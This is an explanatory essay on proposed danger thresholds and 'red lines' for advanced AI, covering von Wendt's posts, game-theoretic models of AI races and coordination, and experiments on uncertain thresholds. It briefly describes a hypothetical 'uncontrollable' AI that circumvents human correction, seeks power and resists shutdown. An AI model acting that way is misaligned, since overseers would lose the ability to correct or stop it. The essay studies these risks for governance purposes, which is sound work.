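# Publicly known danger thresholds for advanced AI and whether they could support governance

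## The proposal to mark where AI becomes dangerous

A danger threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of some property of an AI system beyond which the risk is unacceptable without further measures. The property might be the amount of computation used to train the system, a task it can perform, or the estimated likelihood that it will cause a disaster. The companies that build the most capable models publish such thresholds in their safety policies, some laws contain them, and a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines wants governments to agree on international ones by the end of 2026. Some writers go further and argue that if everyone knew exactly where AI becomes dangerous, developers and states would hold back from that point, because each would know that the others recognized the same threshold.

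Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes under the pen name Karl Olsberg and makes videos about AI risk, developed this idea in two posts, dated 5 August 2022 and 14 May 2023. Both appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people worried about advanced AI debate the subject. The posts are not technical papers and do not settle where AI becomes dangerous, but their reasoning is clear enough to test.

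### What a law against dangerous AI would say

In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, von Wendt (2022) thought that within twenty years people would probably be able to build an AI that threatens human existence before they knew how to control it. The only solution, in his view, would be for everyone to refrain from building such an AI, which would require them to be able to identify it. He therefore asked what a global law against "dangerous AI" would have to include, and where the tipping point lies between the harmless systems of the day, such as the language model GPT-3, and a future system that could cause a catastrophe.

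He also thought that a good answer might achieve much of what a law would. No law forbids eating unidentified mushrooms or drinking aquarium cleaner, yet hardly anyone does either, because people understand that the risk far exceeds the benefit. If AI developers understood equally well which conditions make a system an existential threat, he argued, they might not build one, "at least not for some time", even without a ban, because destroying the world would bring them neither profit nor fame.

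This argument is persuasive when builders know that a system would be catastrophic, but much less so when they think it is probably fine. Unlike someone holding a bottle of aquarium cleaner, a company that puts the chance of disaster at two percent and expects enormous profits otherwise has a reason to go ahead. It would also keep most of the profit while sharing the harm with everyone else. The argument therefore depends heavily on the line being sharp enough that nobody can sincerely but wrongly believe they are on the safe side.

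Von Wendt concluded that the line where AI becomes dangerous must lie somewhere below the most familiar candidate, human-level intelligence across most domains. He argued that a system with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion could conceivably manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image. A system that did match people at everything would already far exceed them in memory and speed. One reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Where are the red lines for AI?* doubted his conclusion, since an AI that only predicts what a skilled human would do next, and then does it, might have human abilities and remain harmless. The reader added that there was no good evidence either way.

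In place of a human benchmark the post offers seven properties that might bear on how dangerous a system is.

| Property | Why more of it might mean more danger |
|---|---|
| Broadness of capabilities | A system that works in many domains has more places in which to behave in unforeseen ways |
| Complexity | Behaviour becomes harder to predict as, for example, the number of parameters in a neural network grows |
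| Opaqueness | People cannot anticipate a system whose workings they cannot follow |
| World model | Wider and more precise knowledge of the world makes for better plans to change it |
| Strategic awareness | A system that grasps that it is itself part of its plans has reason to seek power and resist being switched off |
| Stability (lack of it) | A system that keeps learning or improves itself is less predictable than one that stays fixed after training |
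| Computing power | More power makes a system more capable, and faster decisions leave people less time to correct it |

Every property on the list is a matter of degree. The list is useful for showing the direction in which danger lies, but a legislator who wanted to forbid something would need a number or a test, and only computing power and parameter counts have ready units. Strategic awareness is perhaps the property most relevant to the worry about losing control. When a reader asked which existing systems had more or less of it, von Wendt replied that no current AI had any. The closest analogy he could find was a program that plays Atari games and protects its own figure on the screen. He called the list incomplete and said he did not know how the properties interact, or whether any of them has an absolute threshold that could serve as a red line.

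Two months later, in *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk* (2022), he tried instead to define the kind of AI that lies beyond the line. He called an AI uncontrollable if it can circumvent or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. In *Let's talk about uncontrollable AI*, von Wendt (2022) explained why he preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual term for an AI with the general abilities of a human. He argued that AGI is vague, measures AI against the human mind, and reminds people of science fiction, and that leading laboratories would fight a ban on it because they have committed themselves to building it. He thought few developers would object to the claim that uncontrollable AI is bad. That is surely right, but agreeing commits developers to little, because the definition depends on what happens when people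 try to stop the system, and developers need to know beforehand whether it is uncontrollable. Von Wendt accepted that more research was needed into what makes an AI uncontrollable.

### Kinds of threshold

A developer can measure some of his seven properties before training, but others have to be discovered afterwards. The kinds of threshold now in use differ in much the same way.

A compute threshold is a number of calculations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Developers can work it out before they start, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips and time involved. But compute is only a proxy for danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. A capability threshold is something that a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. This is more closely tied to harm, but measuring it requires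 a good test of the model. A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but for advanced AI it is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because there is no accident record like aviation's. A regulator could combine the three by fixing an acceptable risk, determining which capabilities would exceed it, and using compute to decide which models need testing.

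A red line, in the strict sense, is a danger threshold at which the agreed response is not to proceed. Many thresholds are only triggers for safeguards. For example, a company that finds its model can help a novice with a biological weapon might add filters, guard the model against theft, and release it. If the same capability were a red line, the company would not release the model, or would not finish building it. Because a developer may have to give up a product to respect a red line, but only has to spend time and money when it crosses a trigger, compliance with triggers is weak evidence that developers would stop at red lines. Putting a red line in the wrong place also does more harm than misplacing a trigger. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a red line at that level of ability would have ruled out every chatbot now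 in use.

Others use the phrase "red lines" more loosely. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) applies it to boundaries that AI systems must not cross, and covers both harmful uses by people and harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, propose red lines against existential risk that would constrain both AI systems and the people responsible for them. Von Wendt was concerned with what anyone may build, whereas a rule about use can allow a dangerous system to exist as long as nobody misuses it.

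### Common knowledge and the traffic light

In his second post, *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI*, von Wendt (2023) discussed what people would do if they knew where the line was. He responded to the objection that AGI is inevitable because nobody could get every country to regulate AI, or enforce the rules if they did. He argued that people also coordinate without enforcement. Drivers stop at a red light partly because they may get a fine, but he thought it mattered more that everyone knows the rule and expects everyone else to follow it. That shared expectation also lets drivers with a green light cross without braking. In his view, most people would stop even if there were no fines. He cited work by De Freitas and colleagues on how common knowledge helps people cooperate, and gave money, language and concert starting times as further examples.

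Common knowledge has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. A group has shared knowledge of a fact when every member knows it. It has common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

Suppose that two companies are each about to train a model that a testing institute has found to be uncontrollable. Each would stop if it expected the other to stop, but would otherwise continue. If the institute writes to both in confidence, both know of the danger, but neither knows that the other has been told. Each therefore expects the other to continue, and both do. If the first company then learns through a leak that its rival also received a letter, it may still continue, because it realizes that the rival thinks it is unaware of the danger and may continue for that reason. If the institute instead announces its finding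 with both companies in the room, each sees the other hear it, which removes all of these doubts about what the other knows. Both can then stop, though each still has to trust that the other will.

Von Wendt thought the leaders of the top laboratories would all have to know that continuing the race would probably lead someone to build an uncontrollable AI with the wrong goals, and know that the others understood this too. In *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* (2023), he read remarks by OpenAI's chief executive as a sign that the company might accept red lines if leading developers agreed on them. Grace (2026) shares some of his impatience with fatalism. In *An easy coordination problem?*, she points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

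The example of the two companies works only because each prefers to stop if the other does. If one would rather carry on alone and collect the prize, announcing the danger publicly changes nothing. The comparison with traffic lights favours the proposal, because a driver who runs a red light may well be hit by a truck and so already has a reason to stop. In von Wendt's other main example, nuclear deterrence, the other's threat to retaliate restrains each side. He conceded that this balance is fragile and becomes more so as more countries acquire nuclear weapons.

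Von Wendt listed several grounds for hope: almost nobody wants to destroy the world, few people have the necessary technology, and giving up something not yet built carries no actual cost, unlike giving up fossil fuels. He also listed obstacles, including the "huge potential economic benefits" of an AI that is almost, but not quite, uncontrollable. This obstacle is hard to reconcile with the last ground for hope without a precise line. Forgoing uncontrollable AI may cost nothing, but if nobody knows where it begins, developers also have to forgo some very profitable systems short of it. Another obstacle he listed was that researchers did not understand well what makes an AI uncontrollable.

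### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to the proposal is that there may be no line to find. Von Wendt raised it himself in 2022, writing that there would more likely be "gray areas where the territory becomes increasingly dangerous". He still thought the territory worth mapping. A map could support treaties and more cautious development, and if it showed that a planned system might be dangerous, the people who wanted to build it would have to prove that it could be contained. This is a reasonable defence of research on danger, though a weaker claim than the one about mushrooms. A gray area may justify closer supervision, but it gives competitors no obvious point at which they would all stop.

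The reader of *Where are the red lines for AI?* who had brought up an AI that only imitates skilled humans also asked how long it would take "some idiot" to build a dangerous AI even if people came to a common-sense understanding of which AI not to build. The same reader allowed that far fewer people have access to large amounts of computing power than to aquarium cleaner. By the time of the 2023 post, von Wendt had an answer. There must be no one who both wants to create an uncontrollable AI and is able to. Common knowledge reduces the number of people who want to, and regulation has to reduce the number who are able to, for example by tracking specialised AI chips. This answer is sensible, but it undermines much of the post's purpose. He had offered common knowledge as a way forward in case regulation proved infeasible, and his answer makes it depend on regulation.

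The longest exchange in 2022 concerned access to the outside world. Von Wendt had deliberately left internet connections, sensors and robots off his list. He reasoned that a system that would be dangerous with such access is dangerous without it, because someone may connect it by accident or on purpose, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match nearby. Remmelt Ellen, whom he had thanked for comments on the draft, disagreed. Ellen argued that dynamite is explosive when it leaves the factory, whereas a learning system acquires its most dangerous abilities through long interaction with the world, so access helps create the danger. He also warned that faults can stay hidden in training and appear only under rare conditions. His example was a game-playing program that seemed to have learned to collect a coin but turned out, in a new setting, to be heading for the wall beside it. He wanted red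 lines with a wide margin of safety, partly because he expected some actors to cross them regardless.

Von Wendt replied that he never meant the dynamite as a model of AI. He said the hidden faults proved his point that a system should count as dangerous if it might misbehave outside its training conditions, even if it shows no sign of doing so within them. To some extent the two were answering different questions, since von Wendt was discussing how to classify a finished system and Ellen was discussing how a system becomes dangerous. Ellen's version has a practical advantage, because an inspector can check what a developer connects to a model during training. Von Wendt's reply makes his own hope of "objective, measurable features" harder to fulfil, because a dangerous system that shows no sign of danger could pass a test.

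The argument resumed in February 2026, when Manheim (2026), in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, claimed that AI had already passed most of the plausible red lines. He wrote that unsupervised action online had once seemed an obvious thing to forbid, but companies were now selling it, with approval prompts that users could switch off. He described a pattern in which a capability arrives, people argue about definitions, and deployment continues. A commenter added that progress through many small improvements would probably never offer a clear line, and that a model can score very well on benchmarks and still be far from an existential risk.

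Von Wendt answered that his 2022 post had asked where the lines should be without drawing any. He said the failure of earlier lines was no argument against having them, just as a murder doesn't show that criminal law is unnecessary. If the point of no return is hard to locate, he argued, it is all the more urgent to draw lines before someone crosses it by accident. He now used the term to mean specific rules for developers' decisions, such as how much compute they may use and which safety tests they must run, rather than alarms that halt development when they go off. This is an improvement because a developer can follow a rule about compute without first detecting the danger. But it also moves the line from the danger itself to something regulators can count, so someone has to show that the limit set by the rule is close to the point where the danger begins.

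Manheim and von Wendt largely agreed on enforcement. Manheim holds that red lines are good only if they are enforced, and that each line developers ignore weakens the next. Von Wendt at first thought that an ignored line was itself a useful signal, then granted that too many ignored lines could leave people numb. By this point he was saying that enforcement was needed most, a shift from the 2022 hope that understanding might be enough.

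The remaining dispute is largely about evidence and involves three questions. The first is whether a known threshold would change what developers and states want to do, or only inform them of a danger they would still accept for the potential gains. The second is whether anyone can set such a threshold, given that danger may rise gradually, and detect when a system has crossed it. The third is whether the parties can agree on it in advance, while the systems beyond it are still hypothetical and nobody has built a business on them.

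## What game theory predicts when a danger threshold is known

Whether a known threshold changes what developers want to do depends partly on what they wanted before anyone announced it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, separates two kinds of standoff that are easy to confuse because in both, everyone would be better off if everyone held back, yet they may all go ahead.

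### Prisoners' dilemmas and coordination games

In a prisoners' dilemma, each actor does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a nuclear arms race as an example. Building the weapons costs a country 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each loses the 1 it spent. A country therefore does better by building whether its rival refrains (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2). Both build and end up worse off than if neither had, and telling them this changes nothing because they already know it.

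In a coordination game, each actor wants to hold back as long as the others do. The essay's example is two nuclear-armed countries deciding whether to fire. A country that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets a payoff of −2, so it prefers to hold fire and get 0. But if it expects to be attacked, it does better to strike, because that weakens the blow and gives it −4 instead of −5.

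An outcome is an equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing course alone. The only equilibrium in this prisoners' dilemma is the bad outcome. The coordination game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and the players' beliefs about each other determine which one they reach. Von Wendt's hope that common knowledge could replace enforcement therefore makes sense only for a coordination game, so it matters whether a known danger threshold can turn a prisoners' dilemma into one.

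### Barrett's dividing line

In his work on climate change, Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, found that a danger threshold can support collective action if people know its location precisely enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) set out the full model in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. In the model, identical countries can each reduce emissions, cheaply at first and then, once the cheap methods run out, at a higher cost of cB per unit. Each unit of reduction, whoever pays for it, gives every country a small benefit b by slowing gradual warming. Avoiding a tipping point takes all the cheap units and some of the expensive ones. If the total falls short, each country loses X.

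Nobody knows exactly how much total effort is enough for safety, but every value between Qmin and Qmax is equally likely. A total below Qmin certainly fails, and a total of Qmax certainly succeeds. Between the two, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of safety by 1/(Qmax − Qmin).

Now suppose that the countries together supply Qmax, in equal shares, so that all are safe. One of them considers doing one unit less. It would save the cost cB and forgo the benefit b, a net saving of cB − b. It would also add 1/(Qmax − Qmin) to the chance of catastrophe, which costs it X/(Qmax − Qmin) on average. It sticks to its share only if the added loss is at least as large as the saving:

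X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b, which is the same as X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

The version Barrett and Dannenberg tested on students has ten players, X = 15, cB = 1 and b = 0.05. A player that cuts its effort by one unit saves 0.95. If the range is 10 wide, the cut adds a one-in-ten chance of losing 15, or 1.5 on average, so the player doesn't make it. If the range is 20 wide, the average loss is only 0.75, so the player makes the cut. Staying safe is therefore an equilibrium only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

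The wide range produces a dilemma because that cut would leave the group as a whole worse off. An expensive unit costs 1 and returns 0.05 to each of ten players, so the group saves 0.5 by dropping it. With a range 20 wide, the group also loses 7.5 on average, ten times what the player who makes the cut loses. But each player considers only its own savings and losses, so all of them drop their expensive units, the total falls below Qmin, and catastrophe becomes certain. Even the cheap units, which cost 0.10 and return 0.05, are then not worth buying, so the only remaining equilibrium is for every player to do nothing.

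Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium when the range is narrow. Each player can contribute at most 20 units and the group needs about 150, so a player who expects nothing from the others would waste any money it put in. Knowing the threshold makes the safe outcome possible, but players still need to expect each other to contribute.

In the model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference to players who weigh losses by their average, since an even chance of losing 5 or 25 counts the same as a sure loss of 15. Only uncertainty about where the threshold lies can be destructive, but a little of it improves safety. If players know that 150 units are enough, they aim for 150, whereas if the threshold lies between 145 and 155, they aim for 155. Players become more cautious as the range widens, until it passes the dividing line and their caution collapses.

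### The same sum for AI developers

In Barrett's model, countries avert disaster through their combined efforts. The model needs some changes before it applies to AI developers, who would avert disaster by each holding back. The illustration below uses invented numbers.

Suppose ten developers advance in steps of capability, and each step earns 0.95 for the developer who takes it. The point at which a system becomes catastrophic lies somewhere in a band of steps ahead of them, with every position in the band equally likely. If even one developer passes that point, all ten lose 15. Each developer decides in advance how far to go and finds out only afterwards whether disaster follows. Steps beyond the far end of the band earn nothing.

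If the other nine stop at the near edge of the band, Barrett's calculation applies again to the tenth. In a band ten steps wide, a step brings a gain of 0.95 and an average loss of 1.5, so the tenth stops too. In a band twenty steps wide, the average loss from each step is only 0.75, so it continues to the far edge.

If the line is sharp, meaning the band is only one step wide, there are two equilibria, one in which every developer stops and one in which every developer crosses. If everyone else stops, a developer who crosses gains 0.95 but loses 15, so none wants to cross. If another developer is certain to cross, disaster will happen anyway, and a developer who stops only gives up 0.95. This is worse than the position of Barrett's countries, who can make up for one laggard by doing more themselves, because nine developers who stop cannot make up for a tenth who crosses.

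The good equilibrium requires more trust when the line is less sharp. Suppose that each of the other nine developers will independently either stop at the near edge or go the whole way. With a sharp line, stopping is worthwhile if there is at least a 6 percent chance that all nine will stop, which requires about 74 percent confidence in each. With a band ten steps wide, going all the way earns 9.5, so stopping is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 63 percent, which requires about 95 percent confidence in each. Restraint can also break down gradually in the wider band. If one developer goes three steps in, the others can follow for three steps without adding danger, since the danger depends only on how far the furthest developer has gone, and each earns 2.85 by following.

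A sharp threshold also has a drawback, because developers then know how far they can safely go. Each step short of it earns money and adds no risk, so all ten developers stop just before it. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, countries facing a known threshold behave the same way and, in the good equilibrium, do exactly enough to avoid it. That works if the estimate is right and nobody crosses the threshold by mistake. For AI, many companies would be selling the almost uncontrollable systems whose profits von Wendt had listed as an obstacle.

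The natural remedy is to draw the red line well short of the danger and penalize crossing it. The penalty is needed because everyone knows that one step past such a line is harmless, so fear of disaster no longer keeps anyone behind it. In the illustration, a developer at a red line short of the band must expect to lose at least 0.95 for crossing it. Inside a band twenty steps wide, an expected penalty of 0.20 per step is enough, because the danger itself provides most of the deterrence. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly argue that countries need enforcement on climate where uncertainty is large. Their model is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

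### When developers disagree about the danger

So far every developer has had the same X, the loss it expects from disaster. If one developer expects to lose 5 rather than 15, because it thinks it would be insulated or the damage would be repairable, its dividing line falls to about 5.3 steps. It then goes ahead in a band ten steps wide where its nine rivals would have stopped. Because one developer is enough to cause disaster, the rivals no longer have a reason to stop either, so the least worried developer determines the outcome for all ten.

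Doubt about whether a threshold exists has a similar effect. A developer who sees a 50 percent chance that the danger is real weighs the loss at 7.5, which halves its dividing line to 7.9. A sharp threshold helps here too. If only one profitable step lies past it, a developer who sees a 10 percent chance that the danger is real will still stop, because the expected loss of 1.5 exceeds the gain of 0.95. If ten profitable steps lie past it, going on earns 9.5, and the developer stops only if it thinks the danger is at least 63 percent likely to be real. In practice, a company that doubts a threshold probably sees a lot of profit beyond it.

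*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates when this kind of doubt changes the game. If nobody builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, nothing happens. If somebody does, there is some chance that they lose control of it and both sides suffer doom. Otherwise the builder wins and the other side loses as much as the builder gains. Building is worthwhile against a rival who refrains only if the chance of winning times its value exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. So if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoners' dilemma when the chance of doom is below 10 percent and a coordination game when it is above. The essay disputes a popular online claim that restraint could work only if the chance of doom were well above half. On these assumptions, that claim greatly overstates the chance required.

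The essay's result depends on its ratio of nine to one, though. A reader commented that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. For that leader, the crossover could be far higher. Both sides must also put the chance of doom above the crossover. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the sceptic builds regardless. The worried side expects this and builds as well, because in this model a second builder doesn't make doom more likely and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. The assumption that a second builder adds no risk is doubtful. The discussion below the essay includes the case where a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause the disaster, and in that case refraining can be the best choice whatever the rival does.

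A public threshold could help with all of this if the evidence behind it persuades the sceptics. Otherwise, announcing it only makes the disagreement public.

### The electronic mail game

Two sides that agree completely about the danger may still fail to stop if each has a small doubt about what the other knows. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how even a small doubt of this kind can prevent coordination. His example can be adapted to two AI companies as follows.

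Suppose two companies, A and B, face a decision about a planned system that is probably harmless. If it is harmless, both should carry on. If it is dangerous, both should stop, but a company that stops alone loses more than each would gain by stopping together. Only A learns whether the system is dangerous. If it is, the companies' computers automatically exchange messages: A's alerts B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually ends, and each company sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

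If B receives nothing, the system is probably harmless, so B carries on. If A knows of the danger and has sent its message but received no confirmation, either the message was lost (a probability of 1 percent) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.99 percent). It is therefore slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and will carry on. A would lose more by stopping alone than it would gain if both stopped, so it carries on too. B can work this out. If B has confirmed once and heard nothing back, it is slightly more likely than not that A never got the confirmation and is carrying on, so B does the same. The same reasoning applies however many confirmations they exchange. Even after fifty, when both companies know of the danger, know that the other knows, and know that the other knows that they know, many times over, both carry on.

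Rubinstein concluded that players with a large but finite number of such levels of knowledge are in a very different position from players with common knowledge. *Faulty Communication* extends this result to more realistic timing of messages and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

Companies may be able to cooperate without endless confirmation of what each other knows. People meet for dinner after a single confirmation, without reasoning through fifty levels of what others know. The email game result also depends on one side learning first. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) instead has a mediator inform both players in the same way. Cooperation is then possible with ordinary mutual knowledge, as long as messages rarely fail. For example, suppose a company would lose three times as much by stopping alone as it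 would gain by stopping together with its rival. Once it has received the mediator's message, it should stop if the chance that its rival's message failed is below 25 percent.

Each player knows that the mediator writes to both, whereas the institute in the earlier example wrote to two companies in confidence. In practice, this favours a single public announcement, or an institute known to inform everyone, over a chain of private assurances between rivals.

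### Knowing where rivals are

Von Wendt wanted developers to know where the danger lies. Knowing how far along their rivals are has quite different effects, and most models of AI races are about that kind of knowledge. These models generally contain no threshold, and disaster becomes steadily more likely as developers skimp on safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model of an AI race that later models start from. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, so at full enmity a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

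The danger depends on what the teams know. Putting two teams into the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability matters a lot (maximum of 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, capability matters little (maximum of 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

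Complete ignorance is safest in both settings, but whether private or public knowledge is safer varies. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Both situations become rarer as capability varies more widely, but close races become rare more slowly, so secrecy is safer once capability matters a lot. Lower enmity and a smaller role for capability can make openness safer than secrecy.

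In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a parameter, m, for how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a lottery, and as m grows it approaches the earlier model. Openness was safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races, and in the high-enmity case they plotted, the ranking changed at m = 6. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners on safety. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a rival's chances less, and rivals who can see each other's positions reduce their risk-taking faster than rivals who are guessing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found more danger when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, because each side relies partly on the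 other to take precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with four historical cases. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried its own programme. In the race for long-range missiles, by contrast, Soviet boasting and American guesswork convinced the US Air Force that it was far behind, and the United States built fast. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The other two cases are South Africa's secret bomb and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cases show the mechanism well, but four cases can't test it, especially when the people who built the model picked them. For AI, the answer depends on decisiveness, which the modellers admit is hard to measure.

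*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines the related question of when a state will deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state holds off on deploying unless it catches up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would serve a state's own interest to pause work on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing adds speed, but a racer who wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The central quantity, C, is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. C and the size of the leader's advantage determine which of four "worlds" the states are in.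 The values of C in this table come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which a small lead matters a lot.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if the other does, so both outcomes are equilibria | Evenly matched, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Evenly matched, C above 8.9 |
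| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader somewhat ahead, C between 1.4 and 3.6 |

The Trust world is the one in which von Wendt's proposal could work, and it covers a wide range of costs when neither state is ahead. Subversion shows that the leader's restraint may not persuade the other state to hold back, because a laggard with little to lose may see the leader's pause as its only chance.

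Roussel and colleagues report that uncertainty makes pausing easier. In their formulas, doubling it lowers the level of C at which two evenly matched states pause regardless from 8.9 to 2.2. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their mathematics one of the two states always wins, and the uncertainty only affects how much a lead or a burst of speed helps. This is close to increasing the role of luck in Emery-Xu's model. The result is compatible with Barrett's, despite the apparent contradiction, because uncertainty about who will win weakens the temptation to race, while uncertainty about where the danger lies weakens the fear of going too far.

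The paper's pause is also milder than a red line. A state that pauses develops at full safety and can still win, so if both states pause, they race slowly and the winner is safe. If they instead agreed that nobody may build the system at all, both would give up the prize, and the paper's formulas do not cover that case. Roussel and colleagues also treat the cost C as a fact that both states know, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. This is a substantial gap, because they go on to argue from expert letters, opinion polls and summits that the *perceived* cost is rising.

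Developers can't be confident that rivals have stopped at a red line without learning something about their progress, but race models suggest that full disclosure could set off a sprint between close competitors. As a possible compromise, an inspector could report only whether each developer is below the line. If the inspector can detect a crossing, this would give developers the assurance they need in a coordination game without revealing who is ahead.

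### Whether an uncertain line invites attack

A more alarming argument for locating the threshold is that uncertainty about it can cause war. A state that fears a rival's AI will soon give the rival permanent dominance, but cannot tell when, may attack the rival's data centres, or do worse, before it is too late. This differs from the Preemption world above, where the states only race.

Uncertainty about how close a rival is to the threshold can bring an attack forward, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would lose 100 if the rival crossed and 10 if it attacked to prevent the crossing, and each year there is a 30 percent chance that diplomacy makes an attack unnecessary. If the state knows the rival is more than a year from the threshold, it can safely wait a year and attack only if diplomacy fails. Its expected loss is then 7, compared with 10 for attacking now.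 If there is instead a 5 percent chance that the rival crosses during the year, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 11.7, so the state attacks at once.

But if attacking means losing 20 instead of 10, waiting means losing less, about 18.3, so even the uncertain state waits. The argument works for attacks that bring small losses compared with the yearly danger, such as sabotage that nobody can trace. It is much weaker for missile strikes on a nuclear power. A known line still leaves a motive to attack, and it gives the fearful state a deadline. If the rival has advanced right up to the line, as the earlier illustration suggests it would, that deadline is always close.

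Knowing the threshold is also useless here to a potential attacker that doesn't know how far its rival is from it. Research on preventive wars, which are fought to stop a rival from arming, supports this. Emery-Xu and colleagues report Bas and Coe's finding that the estimated time until a state completes its weapons predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the Emery-Xu study, describes a model by Debs and Monteiro in which such a war can happen only if the arming state has private information about its capabilities. Both results make secrecy about progress at least as plausible a cause of attack as vagueness about the threshold.

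The war argument also concerns the threshold at which AI makes its owner dominant, while von Wendt's concerns the one at which nobody can control it. A state that knew its next system would be uncontrollable would have its own reason to stop, and a rival would have no need to attack if it believed this. But a state approaching dominance has a strong reason to continue. If the two thresholds are close together, or if governments disagree about which comes first, announcing a threshold could reassure one government and alarm another.

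## Laboratory experiments on known and uncertain thresholds

In Barrett's model, countries can avoid catastrophe only if they know precisely enough where the threshold lies. Real people might do better than the model predicts, because many are more generous than it assumes, or they might do worse if they don't trust each other. Economists and psychologists have tested this by having volunteers play the game for small sums of money.

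### Playing with and without a known threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1 for a common pot, and every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pot held too few chips at the end, each member lost €15. A separate fund of €20 per student ensured that nobody left owing money.

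Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these statements and knew they were not binding. After the students bought their chips, a spinning wheel on a computer screen settled any unknown values. Ten groups played each of four versions.

| What the groups knew | Average pot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (150 chips) and loss (€15) | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
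| Threshold, but the loss could be €10 to €20 | 155.5 chips | All 10 avoided it |
| Loss, but the threshold could be 100 to 200 chips | 77.2 chips | 9 had no chance; one lowered the probability of catastrophe to 93% and still suffered it |
| Neither | 79.9 chips | 7 had no chance; three lowered the probability to 91%, 86% and 80% and still suffered it |

As the model predicts, groups did no worse when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but far worse when they didn't know where the threshold lay. The students had good reason to cooperate in this third version too. If all ten had bought all their chips, the group would have been certain to avoid catastrophe and each student would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

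Players contributed even though the model predicts an empty pot when the threshold is this uncertain. About a third bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price. Each of these chips cost its buyer a net five cents and gave the other nine players 45 cents in total, so buying them was a cheap way to help the others. It did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because ten players with ten chips each reach only 100, the bottom of the range.

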